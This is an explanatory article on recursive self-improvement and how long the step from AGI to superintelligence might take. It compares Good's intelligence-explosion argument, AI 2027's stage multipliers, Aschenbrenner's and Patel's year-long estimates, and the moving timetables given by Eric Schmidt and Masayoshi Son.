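# Recursive self-improvement and the time from AGI to superintelligence: scenarios, investor commentary and forecasts

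## What the interval is and what recursive self-improvement means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches capable people at nearly all cognitive work. Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that is much better than the best people at nearly all of it. Nobody knows how much time would separate the two. Estimates of this interval run from months to decades, and some writers doubt there would be any sudden jump. Researchers often call the transition from roughly human level to far beyond it a "takeoff".

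Much of the disagreement is over recursive self-improvement (RSI), in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps more. If the help compounds quickly, the interval from AGI to superintelligence is short, leaving little time for safety research or for governments to react. Rapid compounding would also widen the gap between the leading AI company and a rival a few months behind.

### Good's argument

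The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent machine", one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) makes explicit that the process repeats, which Good left implicit. The first AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than the last at AI research and other intellectual work.

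The conclusion needs more than this, because machines can keep improving forever without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 20% better, and the successor designs one that is 10% better. The next gain is 5%, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, as Good required, but none ever reaches 1.5 times the ability of the first.

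In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) name two reasons the explosion may not follow. Returns may diminish as new ideas become harder to find, as in the example above, or the loop may hit a bottleneck, an input such as computing power that AI research needs but AI cannot quickly supply. Even large gains add up slowly if each turn of the loop takes a year. Ord argues that modellers have neglected this "generation time", the time from one AI system to the improved system it helps to build.

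Good's argument also starts too late to explain the time from AGI to superintelligence, because an ultraintelligent machine is already superhuman. In present-day versions, the self-improvement loop starts earlier and requires only an AI that is good at AI research, which might still be worse than people at medicine or law.

### Which parts of AI progress can AI speed up?

A modern AI system gains its abilities in training, when computers adjust the billions of numbers inside it to fit large amounts of data. Developers can improve the next system by using more computing power for training, finding better algorithms, or gathering more and better data. The usual measure of progress in algorithms is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as the computing power needed for a given capability falls. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this efficiency rose by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026,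 or about 2.5 times a year, based on the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model.

AI can help most directly with improving algorithms, because that work consists of ideas, code and experiments. Ord lists early cases of AI finding better methods for training neural networks and a more efficient way to multiply matrices, the basic arithmetic of these systems.

AI can write and grade training data, but *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) reviews evidence that models lose diversity and degrade when successive generations learn from AI-made text. AI is slower to increase the supply of computing power. It can help to design chips, and its earnings can pay for more of them, but somebody still has to build the factories and the power supply.

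For this reason, arguments for a very short interval rely heavily on software improvements. In the purest version, AI researchers keep improving the algorithms while the stock of chips stays the same. Chips still matter in this version because laboratories need them to test ideas and to train and run models.

### The meanings of recursive self-improvement

People use the term RSI for very different degrees of AI involvement. Ord uses it for everything from cases where humans still do almost all the work to cases where AI does all of it, and includes loops whose gains soon fade. By that standard, RSI is not new. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, points out in Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) also uses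 the term loosely, for AI "contributing to speeding up" AI research.

Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define recursive self-improvement (RSI) much more strictly in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They reserve the term for a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor" and write that AI has not reached that point. Scribner (2026), in *The AI doomsday fear hidden in self-improving AI*, likewise defines RSI as AI building better versions of itself without human guidance.

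In intermediate cases, people and AI share the work of AI development. Weston and Foerster (2025), in *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, argue that developers should aim for "co-improvement", with human researchers and AI working together from the first idea to the experiment. Favaro and Clark describe a future in which AI does much of the development while people still set research directions and judge the results. They think Anthropic is probably heading there.

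The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy made a different distinction, between weak and strong RSI, which Zhang and colleagues adopt. Weak RSI makes a system better at its tasks within a fixed method, with diminishing gains, while strong RSI makes the system better at improving itself. Zhang and colleagues judge that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong form. Their survey mostly covers single systems that revise their own prompts, code or internal numbers. An AI company is a larger loop of people, models and chips, in which one model helps to produce a different one. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" is. Ord avoids this problem by using the term both for a system that edits its own files and for one that builds an entirely new system.

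Two people can agree that recursive self-improvement has begun and still disagree by decades about the time from AGI to superintelligence. To resolve that disagreement, they would need to settle whether each round of improvement contributes enough to the next for progress to keep accelerating.

### Automation, acceleration and explosion

Cunningham and colleagues prefer to avoid the term RSI and to separate the claims it combines. AI research is *automatable* once AI can make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers, at the same cost. A laboratory might still employ people at that point, because of regulation or slow adoption. *Self-sustaining acceleration* means that AI is enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities even if outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power, stop growing. They reserve *intelligence explosion* for capabilities that go to infinity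 in finite time. Most other writers use that phrase more loosely, for any very rapid rise in capabilities caused by RSI.

A hypothetical example shows how much these claims differ. Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, doubles every 12 months, and AI tools then cut the doubling time to 6 months, where it stays. Progress is twice as fast as before, and RSI in the loose sense is occurring, but the doubling time is no longer shrinking.

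Suppose instead that the doublings take 12 months, then 6, 4 and 3, with the tenth taking a tenth as long as the first. This acceleration is self-sustaining, provided that no outside input is growing. Growth is faster than exponential, but it never becomes infinite at a fixed date, because the total time taken by the doublings increases without limit. Ord draws attention to this type of growth and thinks that much recent modelling has overlooked it.

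If instead the doublings take 12 months, then 6, then 3, with each half as long as the last, any number of them fits into 24 months. This is an explosion in the strict mathematical sense. Ord shows that it requires the generation time to shrink rapidly towards zero, and doubts that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite. Some limit would constrain growth first, so the practical question is how far capability would climb before then.

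### The milestones

The term "AGI" is too vague to mark when the interval starts. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has largely replaced it with a series of narrower milestones, whose names have become common in the debate. The wording below draws on the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) and two later updates, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) and *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

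| Milestone | What it means |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder (AC) | The leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) | A company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | AI matches or beats the top human experts at almost every kind of cognitive work. |
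| Superintelligence (ASI) | AI exceeds the best humans by twice the margin by which they exceed the median professional, at virtually all cognitive tasks. |

AC and SAR differ mainly in "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, picking experiments and learning from the results. TED-AI is the milestone closest to AGI as defined above. The group's test for it is whether the AI could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in the United States if given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

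The group sets a high bar for ASI. It measures the margins in standard deviations, so if the best human at some task is 4 standard deviations above the median professional, ASI has to be 12 above. The group also concedes that its step from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough, and any estimate of the time from SAR to ASI depends on that step.

The length of the interval can depend heavily on which milestones mark its start and end. In a hypothetical example, a company reaches AC in January 2028, SAR in January 2029, TED-AI in September 2029 and ASI in January 2030. The interval to ASI is four months if measured from TED-AI and two years if measured from AC. Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, at one point counts a system that can fully automate AI research as superintelligence. In this example, that definition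 would place superintelligence at SAR, eight months before TED-AI.

The relabelling above produced a larger change than a real disagreement between two members of the forecasting group about how quickly AI acquires research taste. According to a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, replacing Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate with a colleague's lower one lengthens the path from AC to ASI from 1 year to 1.75 years.

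Forecast dates depend just as much on definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra warns on the blog Planned Obsolescence that definitions matter more as the milestone gets nearer, because a change of definition can easily double or triple the median forecast of someone who expects powerful AI within a few years.

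### Scenarios and forecasts

A scenario describes one concrete path, with events in order and often dated. A forecast spreads probability over many paths, including ones in which little happens. *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a scenario. According to *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), the scenario's path from full coding automation to superintelligence takes up the year 2027.

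The same people's median forecasts were one to three years later than the scenario's dates. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median date for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than AC, was 2028, and Eli Lifland's was 2030. These forecasts are consistent with the scenario because the most likely single path can easily reach a milestone before the median date.

In December 2025, Lifland forecast a 30% chance that AC would lead to ASI in under one year and a 60% chance that it would do so in under three, leaving 40% for three years or more. In some runs of the group's model, progress fizzles out, with no superintelligence until more computing power becomes available. A single scenario cannot represent all the outcomes in that 40%, but scenarios can help planners prepare for several plausible futures. Sarma and colleagues think planners should use even forecasts this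 way, much as defence planners prepare for a war they consider unlikely.

### Three positions on the interval

The shortest estimates come mainly from scenario writers and put the interval at about a year, sometimes less. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* summarizes a scenario in which AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028. Mowshowitz states the underlying assumption that a company with a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can use it to build better AI, and so quickly reach top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) or superintelligence (ASI). This can happen only if research skill carries over to other work and a shortage of chips for experiments does not slow the loop.

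Investors and executives more often speak of a few years. On this view, AI speeds up its own development, but some parts of the work stay slow and limit the pace of the rest. Favaro and Clark report a small case of this at Anthropic, where AI now produces so much code that human review has become a bottleneck. Lifland's odds also fit this timeline, with a median between one and three years.

Sceptics expect a long interval between AGI and superintelligence, or no distinct jump at all. Some doubt that the self-improvement loop exists. Zhang and colleagues point to experiments in which models that revise their own work stop improving after a few rounds. Others accept the loop but think it will run short of chips, energy or new ideas, so that progress that now looks exponential will level off. Favaro and Clark consider such a stall possible but unlikely, and write that no capability they can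 measure has yet begun to level off.

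## Scenario writers: about a year from automated research to superintelligence

The idea that superintelligence could follow AGI very quickly reached the public mostly through stories. Philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) supplied much of the vocabulary. It divided takeoffs into fast (days or less), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or more). In 2015 Tim Urban retold the argument for general readers on the blog Wait But Why, with a cartoon of a stick figure standing on a graph just before the line shoots upwards. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs an investment fund, reprinted the cartoon in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024).

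Aschenbrenner and AI 2027 both forecast about a year between automated AI research and superintelligence. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, came round to a similar view in November 2026. All three count from when AI takes over AI research, or at least the coding part of it.

### From chips to 100 million researchers

In the chapter *From AGI to Superintelligence*, Aschenbrenner expects fleets of tens of millions of AI chips by 2027. To estimate how much research they could do, he assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) a minute, and that running a frontier model will cost roughly as much per token as it did in 2024. The fleet could then do the work of perhaps 100 million human researchers, day and night, though some chips would have to be kept free for experiments and training.

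At 100 tokens a minute, 100 million researchers would produce 10 billion tokens a minute, or about 14 trillion a day, which Aschenbrenner describes as an entire internet's worth of text. If 20 million chips did this work, each would have to produce 500 tokens a minute, enough for the thinking of five people.

These are human-equivalents, so the same chips could instead run 1 million copies at 100 times human speed. Aschenbrenner thinks the automated researchers would first work on making themselves faster. He points out that Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash came only a year after the original GPT-4 and ran about ten times faster, with similar scores on reasoning tests. If a few hundred people could find that speed-up in a year, he expects the AI researchers to find similar ones very quickly.

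A leading laboratory had a few hundred researchers when Aschenbrenner was writing. Replacing them with 100 million automated researchers would multiply research effort by several hundred thousand, and their higher speed would bring the figure to a million or more. Aschenbrenner assumes that progress would be only ten times faster, and calls even that conservative.

Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves by half an order of magnitude a year, a factor of about three. At ten times that pace, a decade of progress would take one year, and efficiency would rise by five orders of magnitude, or 100,000-fold. He compares this to the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or from a preschooler to a smart high-school student, but starting from an AI as good as an expert researcher. Cunningham and colleagues estimate a slower trend of 2.5 times a year, which would multiply efficiency by about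 10,000 over a decade.

The number of chips matters very little to Aschenbrenner's argument. He discounts extra labour so heavily that the argument would be almost the same with 10 million researchers instead of 100 million. It depends on the tenfold acceleration, which he does not calculate from the size of the workforce but bases on his judgement of how much better an enormous number of excellent researchers could use a limited supply of chips.

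### How Aschenbrenner answers the bottlenecks

He regards experimental compute, the computing power available for testing ideas, as the most important bottleneck. A million times more researchers would still have to share the same chips. His reply is a list of ways to get more from each experiment:

- Researchers can test many ideas on a small scale. The original transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed eight chips for a few days. By the time AI automates research, Aschenbrenner expects a training cluster to be able to run 100,000 experiments the size of GPT-4 in a year.
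- Careful checking would prevent wasted runs. Colleagues at AI laboratories told him that avoiding trivial bugs and running only the most informative experiments could save a factor of 3 to 10 on most projects.
- AI researchers that had studied every earlier experiment could predict many results without running the test, as senior human researchers already do for their interns.
- Every gain in efficiency frees chips for further experiments.

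The counterargument Aschenbrenner finds most compelling comes from his friend James Bradbury. Universities employ tens of thousands of machine learning researchers, yet a much smaller number of people at AI companies produce most of the progress at the frontier. Bradbury attributes this to the academics' lack of computing power. Aschenbrenner answers that most of them worked on other problems, that they lack the companies' unpublished knowledge, and that they cannot copy themselves or work at 100 times human speed. Those differences are real, but Bradbury's argument is about how much progress the academics would have made with the right knowledge and the same few chips, and the differences do not show that.

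Another worry is that the last few parts of a researcher's job will be hard to automate. When AI does 70% of a job, the remaining 30% soon limits the overall speed. Aschenbrenner accepts this and gives a slower timetable, in which AI speeds up research by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, by 3 times or more in 2027–28, and by 10 times or more in 2028–29, when superintelligence arrives. Almost all of the delay comes before full automation, so the time from there to superintelligence is still about a year.

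New ideas may also become harder to find, so the extra researchers might only keep progress at its old rate. Aschenbrenner accepts the economic model behind this objection but disputes the numbers. He estimates that algorithms improved 100-fold in four years while the effective research staff of a leading laboratory grew perhaps tenfold. Continuing at that pace for four more years might therefore take thousands of researchers, but he expects automation to provide the equivalent of 100 million.

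Aschenbrenner also concludes from these figures that progress would keep accelerating on its own. If algorithms become 100 times more efficient, the same chips can run 100 times as many AI researchers, and the next 100-fold improvement needs only about ten times as many. But the laboratories' computing power also grew during those four years, and the extra chips may account for some of the 100-fold gain. He argues that even if the feedback loop eventually fades, a million-fold increase in research effort could first produce a very large one-time gain.

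He also considers whether algorithmic improvement could reach a limit. An improvement of 25 orders of magnitude seems impossible to him, because it would mean training GPT-4 with fewer than ten arithmetic operations. Five orders of magnitude seem plausible, since current methods are crude and people learn from far less data than AI models do.

Large training runs are a further obstacle because they take months. Aschenbrenner suggests doing only one or two during the year, or giving up one of the five orders of magnitude to finish a run in days. He rejects an overnight explosion and mainly expects one that takes a year, with a range from a few months to a few years.

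### AI 2027: four stages and their multipliers

Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025), in *AI 2027*, turned a similar argument into a dated story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. They wrote it one period at a time, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. In the story, OpenBrain's AI agents automate most of its research by the middle of 2027 and make progress ten times faster. The company then creates Agent-4, a superhuman AI researcher.

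Two of the team, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), give the numbers behind the plot in a supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*. They divide the path into stages and make two estimates for each. The first is how long people would need to reach the next stage without AI's help, with a fixed number of researchers and chips. The second is a progress multiplier, which measures how much faster AI software improves with AI's help than without it. With a multiplier of 5, one week of research achieves what would otherwise take five weeks.

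| Stage | Date in the scenario | Median forecast | Multiplier | Time to the next stage at human-only speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 (assumed) | 5 | 4 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | July 2027 | 25 | 19 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | November 2027 | November 2027 | 250 | 95 years |
| Artificial superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 | 2,000 | – |

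The superhuman coder does the coding part of AI research as well as the company's best engineer but 30 times faster, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. The superhuman AI researcher meets the same standard for the whole job, including choosing experiments. This standard is stricter than the SAR milestone in the group's later model, which has no fixed speed or number of copies. A superintelligent AI researcher exceeds the best human researcher by twice the gap between the company's best and median researchers. Artificial superintelligence has that kind of superiority in every cognitive task.

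The human-only times add up to 118 years. The same work takes nine months in the scenario and thirteen in the median forecast. Most of it is in the last stage, which would take people 95 years and which Kokotajlo and Lifland expect AI to do in about two months.

### Where the multipliers come from

The first multiplier is only 5, even though coding might go 100 times faster with so many fast copies, because researchers still have to wait for experiments and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate each benefit separately. For example, they estimate that moving chips quickly to the most urgent project makes research 1.5 to 3 times faster, and that catching wasteful runs makes it 1.2 to 2 times faster. Multiplying all the estimates gives 5.8, which they round down to 5 and describe as a guess.

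For the superhuman AI researcher, the same method gives a multiplier of 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and tried two other methods. In the first, they imagined everyone at the company working 30 times faster with no extra chips. From small, informal polls of researchers, they estimated that each unit of work would then yield only about 22% as much, so research would go about 7 times faster. They multiplied this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making every worker as good as the best, then lowered the total to 26 because the copies would be so alike.

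The other route starts from interviews with five current or former employees of frontier AI companies and gives 24. The agreement between 24 and 26 offers limited reassurance because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5 for better workers. That factor comes from a survey in which the authors asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person instead of the median one. The median answer was 6.25 times.

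The later multipliers extrapolate beyond any human researcher. In the same survey, skill at choosing and interpreting experiments accounted for a factor of 3.25. A superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, which raises the multiplier about tenfold (3.25 × 3.25), from 25 to 250. Kokotajlo and Lifland then multiply by 8 to get 2,000 for superintelligence. They think there is plenty of room above the human range because they see no sign that returns to skill flatten among the best researchers.

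Kokotajlo and Lifland also use this to answer the common objection that if AI cannot speed up some task that takes 10% of researchers' time, research as a whole can never go more than ten times faster. They reply that a better researcher chooses different experiments. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, progress doubles even when every step takes as long as before. Their co-author Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that smarter researchers also use computing power more efficiently, so a shortage of chips need not stretch the process over decades.

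### Redoing one stage by hand

People alone would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. If AI made research 25 times faster throughout, this stage would take 19 ÷ 25 = 0.76 years, or about nine months. At 250 times faster, it would take 19 ÷ 250 = 0.076 years, or four weeks. The multiplier rises from 25 to 250 during the stage, so the time needed is somewhere between four weeks and nine months.

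To find it, we can split the 19 years of work into four parts of 4.75 years each. The multiplier grows exponentially, so each part goes about 1.8 times faster than the one before.

| Part of the work | Multiplier halfway through | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|
| First 4.75 years | 33.3 | 7.4 weeks |
| Second 4.75 years | 59.3 | 4.2 weeks |
| Third 4.75 years | 105 | 2.4 weeks |
| Last 4.75 years | 187 | 1.3 weeks |
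| All 19 years | | 15.3 weeks |

The total is 0.29 years. Splitting the work into infinitely many parts instead of four gives 19 × (1/25 − 1/250) ÷ ln 10 = 0.30 years, matching the 0.3 years Kokotajlo and Lifland report from their simulation. The first quarter of the work takes nearly half the time, so the interval depends most on how much the AI helps at the start. Halving the multipliers would double the interval to about seven months.

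The 19-year estimate already accounts for diminishing returns. Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it takes 10 years of human research to reach an AI as good as the company's median researcher, and 5 more to reach the superhuman AI researcher. That second step increases total effort by half, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is by definition twice as large, so total effort has to grow by half twice, to about 34 years (15 × 1.5 × 1.5), which is 19 more than 15.

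They also consider a case in which the first gap takes 10 years instead of 5. Effort then doubles from 10 years to 20 and has to double twice more to reach 80, so the stage would take people 60 years. With the same multipliers, this plausible change to one input triples the calendar time, from 15 weeks to about 11 months.

The authors' 80% range for this stage runs from about two weeks to 56 years, and their 80% range for the date of superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch gave a median of one year for the same stage, over three times as long as the authors' figure. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". The AI Futures Model replaced the forecast that month and put full coding automation three to five years later, according to *AI Futures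 Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025).

One of their assumptions especially favours a short interval. In their central case, AI's research ability doubles about four times each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the number of doublings is above 1. Tom Davidson, whose earlier model they draw on, estimated 2 in 2022 and had lowered that to 1.2 by the time they wrote. Kokotajlo and Lifland think Davidson gives too little weight to abilities that older methods could not have reached with any amount of computing power. They may be right, but they acknowledge that such gains are hard to measure.

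### Patel's analogy with mathematics

AI 2027 and *Situational Awareness* relied on guesses about what AI would be able to do. By November 2026 there was much more evidence, and Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues from what AI had already done. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. He now thinks AI could match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and expects superintelligence by 2030. By superintelligence he means AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field, which is closer to TED-AI than to the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence.

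Patel's first premise is that AI already speeds up AI research, and his main evidence is an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation organisation METR. His second is that AI improves extraordinarily fast where a computer or an expert can check the answer. His example is mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could solve hardly any high-school competition problems. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026, it began to solve open research problems, and then solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

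Patel argues that AI research has similar checks. In a follow-up, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) cites how well a model predicts text it did not see in training, which is what the first phase of training tries to improve. Other measures include how fast a model learns an unfamiliar video game and whether a model trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

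Patel adds that progress in AI comes largely from persistent searching and combining ideas from neighbouring fields, which AI mathematicians excel at. He gives the example of the transformer, published in 2017. Several researchers had already identified its central mechanism, and the AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier. Patel expects AI to find many more such combinations that people have missed.

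The last premise is that better learning methods help with everything. Researchers invented the transformer to improve translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. So Patel thinks an AI that is excellent only at AI research could produce systems that are good at most things. He expects it to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, which is about six years' worth. In the follow-up, Patel says the result would be a system with the general abilities of a person, on track to become better than people at everything soon afterwards. By a stricter definition of superintelligence, his interval is therefore somewhat longer than a year.

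### Ord's objection and Patel's answer

Patel quotes an objection from Ord's essay *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published three months earlier. Ord points out that machines took over calculation in the twentieth century and then much of the manipulation of formulas, without making mathematicians unnecessary. Proof may be next, but the harder work of choosing which questions to ask and opening new fields would remain.

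Choosing questions is hard because there are so many. The mathematical statements that fit on one line of a journal page outnumber the particles in the observable universe. Even a machine that proved a true one every microsecond would not reach an important problem by chance before the stars burned out. Mathematicians find good questions without going through the bad ones, and Ord sees very little evidence that AI can do this. He also sees no obvious way to train AI to do it, because there is no automatic check for a good question.

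New fields can matter even more. Probability theory let mathematicians ask questions that nobody could have stated before, and Ord thinks nothing fundamental prevented the ancient Greeks from inventing it. He accepts that AI could learn to do such work very soon.

Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of these abilities. More importantly, he thinks AI research has different aims from mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a hundred settled conjectures. An AI company wants a training method that works, whether or not anyone knows why. Patel notes that the past fifteen years of deep learning progress needed little new theory.

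This answers the point about new fields well, but it is weaker on the choice of questions, because AI researchers also face far more possible experiments than they could ever run. A wrong turn in a proof wastes a little computing time, while a bad large-scale experiment can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. The analogy with mathematics therefore works best for ideas that researchers can test with little computing power and whose results still hold in much larger models. For other ideas, AI would need the research taste that separates a superhuman coder from a superhuman AI researcher in AI 2027.

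### What the arguments have in common

All these writers estimate about a year, but they differ widely on how much progress that year would contain. Aschenbrenner fits in ten years of algorithmic progress, Patel about six years of AI progress of all kinds, and Kokotajlo and Lifland 118 years of human-only work. At Aschenbrenner's tenfold speed, those 118 years of work would take almost twelve years. The comparison is rough because Kokotajlo and Lifland assume a fixed number of researchers and chips, while the numbers of both grew during the period Aschenbrenner extrapolates from. Still, the writers' agreement on a year is weak evidence that the estimate is right.

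They do share several premises, including that AI can automate AI research before it can do most other work. Aschenbrenner describes the job as reading papers, having ideas, running experiments and interpreting the results, all of which can be done on a computer without robots. Kokotajlo and Lifland add that AI companies have strong reasons to automate their own research first. Patel points out that GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but cannot edit his videos, and he does not think it needs to.

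They also assume that many large improvements in AI methods remain to be found, and that automated researchers improve faster than the remaining discoveries get harder. Otherwise, automation would bring a burst of progress that soon fades.

Finally, the scenario writers expect skill at AI research to lead quickly to skill at everything else. Aschenbrenner thinks automated researchers would soon remove the limits that kept AI from doing other cognitive work. Kokotajlo and Lifland treat the spread to all other fields as about half the size of the jump from a superhuman to a superintelligent AI researcher. The economist Karthik Tadepalli considers this the most disputed step in the argument. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* that people who expect a longer interval often accept that AI will automate AI research but doubt that this is enough, because AI may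 need data from medicine, law or business that no amount of AI research can supply.

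## Investors and executives: timetables of a few years

Scenario writers explain, at least roughly, how AI would get from automated research to superintelligence. Investors and company leaders more often give only a date for each milestone, so readers have to work out the time between them. Most of them mention recursive self-improvement, but few estimate how fast it would proceed.

### Schmidt's "San Francisco consensus"

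Eric Schmidt was Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. Al-Sibai's *Former Google CEO Warns That AI Is About to Escape Human Control* describes an April 2025 talk in which Schmidt predicted AGI, or human-level AI, within "three to five years". Superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than all humans put together, would arrive "within six years, just based on scaling". Schmidt attributed this second date to the "San Francisco consensus", his joking name for things that only people in that city believe.

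If both dates are counted from the talk, AGI arrives between 2028 and 2030 and superintelligence by 2031. The interval is then one to three years, or less if superintelligence arrives before 2031. The timetable is bold because outdoing all of humanity combined is much harder than outdoing the best individual experts.

"Scaling" means training larger models with more data and computing power, which does not require RSI. But Schmidt also spoke of AI improving itself, so it is unclear from the April version how much of the step from AGI to superintelligence depends on RSI. RSI has a larger role in his later versions. At Harvard in December 2025 he gave a timetable of four years. The Harvard Crimson's *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* presents this as his date for AI that learns on its own, which is what Schmidt means by RSI. He added that "this is not true today."

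In March 2026, Schmidt told the Abundance Summit that people in San Francisco expected superintelligence within two to three years, according to a transcript in The Singju Post (2026). The expected date had moved from 2031 to 2028 or 2029 in eleven months. In his account, RSI alone now leads to superintelligence. He imagines a company with a thousand excellent AI researchers that switches on an AI research agent and runs as many copies of it as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million. Progress then becomes much steeper, which he calls "essentially a superintelligence moment". He no longer treats AGI as a separate milestone, so his forecast gives no interval between AGI and superintelligence.

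The story also gives no figure for how much faster a million agents would make research. Aschenbrenner imagined 100 times as many agents but assumed research would speed up only tenfold, because chips would be limited. Schmidt does name electricity as a limit. In the same talk he cites an estimate that the United States will be short of 92 gigawatts of power by 2030, the output of about 60 nuclear plants, but he does not say how the shortage would affect the timetable.

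Schmidt's evidence comes mainly from programming. A programmer at a startup told him that he writes a specification and a test in the evening, starts the AI at seven and goes to bed. By four in the morning the AI has finished work that Schmidt thinks would once have taken ten Google programmers six months. This is good evidence that AI can automate coding when a test can check the result, but little evidence that it can handle the next stage, where it has to decide which experiments are worth running.

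Schmidt was more cautious than the consensus he described. He had just spent a week reviewing work on RSI and found that scientists did not agree on the approach. In laboratory tests, RSI worked only in limited cases that were "kind of demos", and he thought it too early to know whether another breakthrough was necessary. He may have changed his mind since. The headline of *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt* (Mark, 2026), a post on an investment blog, quotes him as calling RSI shocking and "happening now". It is unclear whether he meant the fully independent learning he had described in March or was using the term more loosely.

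### Son's moving milestones

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, has been predicting superhuman AI for longer. The table below draws on Pressman's *Computers Will Be Smarter Than People In 30 Years, SoftBank CEO Says* (2017), CNN's report on the 2023 speech, an AI News report (2024), and AsiaOne's *Talk of a bubble is 'blasphemy against AI', says SoftBank's Son* (2026).

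| Speech | Milestone | Son's definition | Expected by | Implied interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2017 | AI exceeds human intelligence | 1,000 times the average person's IQ | 2047 | None (one milestone) |
| October 2023 | AGI | 10 times the intelligence of all humans combined | 2033 | |
| | Superintelligence | 10,000 times human intelligence | 2043 | 10 years |
| June 2024 | AGI | A human "genius", 1 to 10 times as smart as a person | 2030 | |
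| | Superintelligence | 10,000 times as smart as humans | 2035 | 5 years |
| June 2026 | Superintelligence | 10,000 times as smart as a human | No date | None |

Between October 2023 and June 2024, Son moved his date for superintelligence eight years closer and halved the interval between AGI and superintelligence. He changed his definition of AGI even more, from ten times all human intelligence combined, which most people would call superintelligence, to the intelligence of one very clever person. If we could add up intelligence across 8 billion people, this would lower the bar for AGI by a factor of at least 8 billion, yet he moved the date for AGI by only three years.

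The 2023 definitions make sense only if both figures compare AI with humanity as a whole. Otherwise AGI, at ten times as smart as everyone combined, would already be far beyond a superintelligence equal to 10,000 people. With humanity as the baseline for both, AI had to become 1,000 times smarter in the ten years after AGI, doubling about once a year. The 2024 version requires a 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold increase in five years, or a doubling every four and a half to six months.

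None of these multiples has a clear meaning. IQ scores rank people around an average of 100, so nobody knows what 1,000 times the average would look like. The reports of the two speeches also contain no explanation of how AI would improve at either pace, apart from Son's remark in 2023 that AI was already "self learning, self training, and self inferencing".

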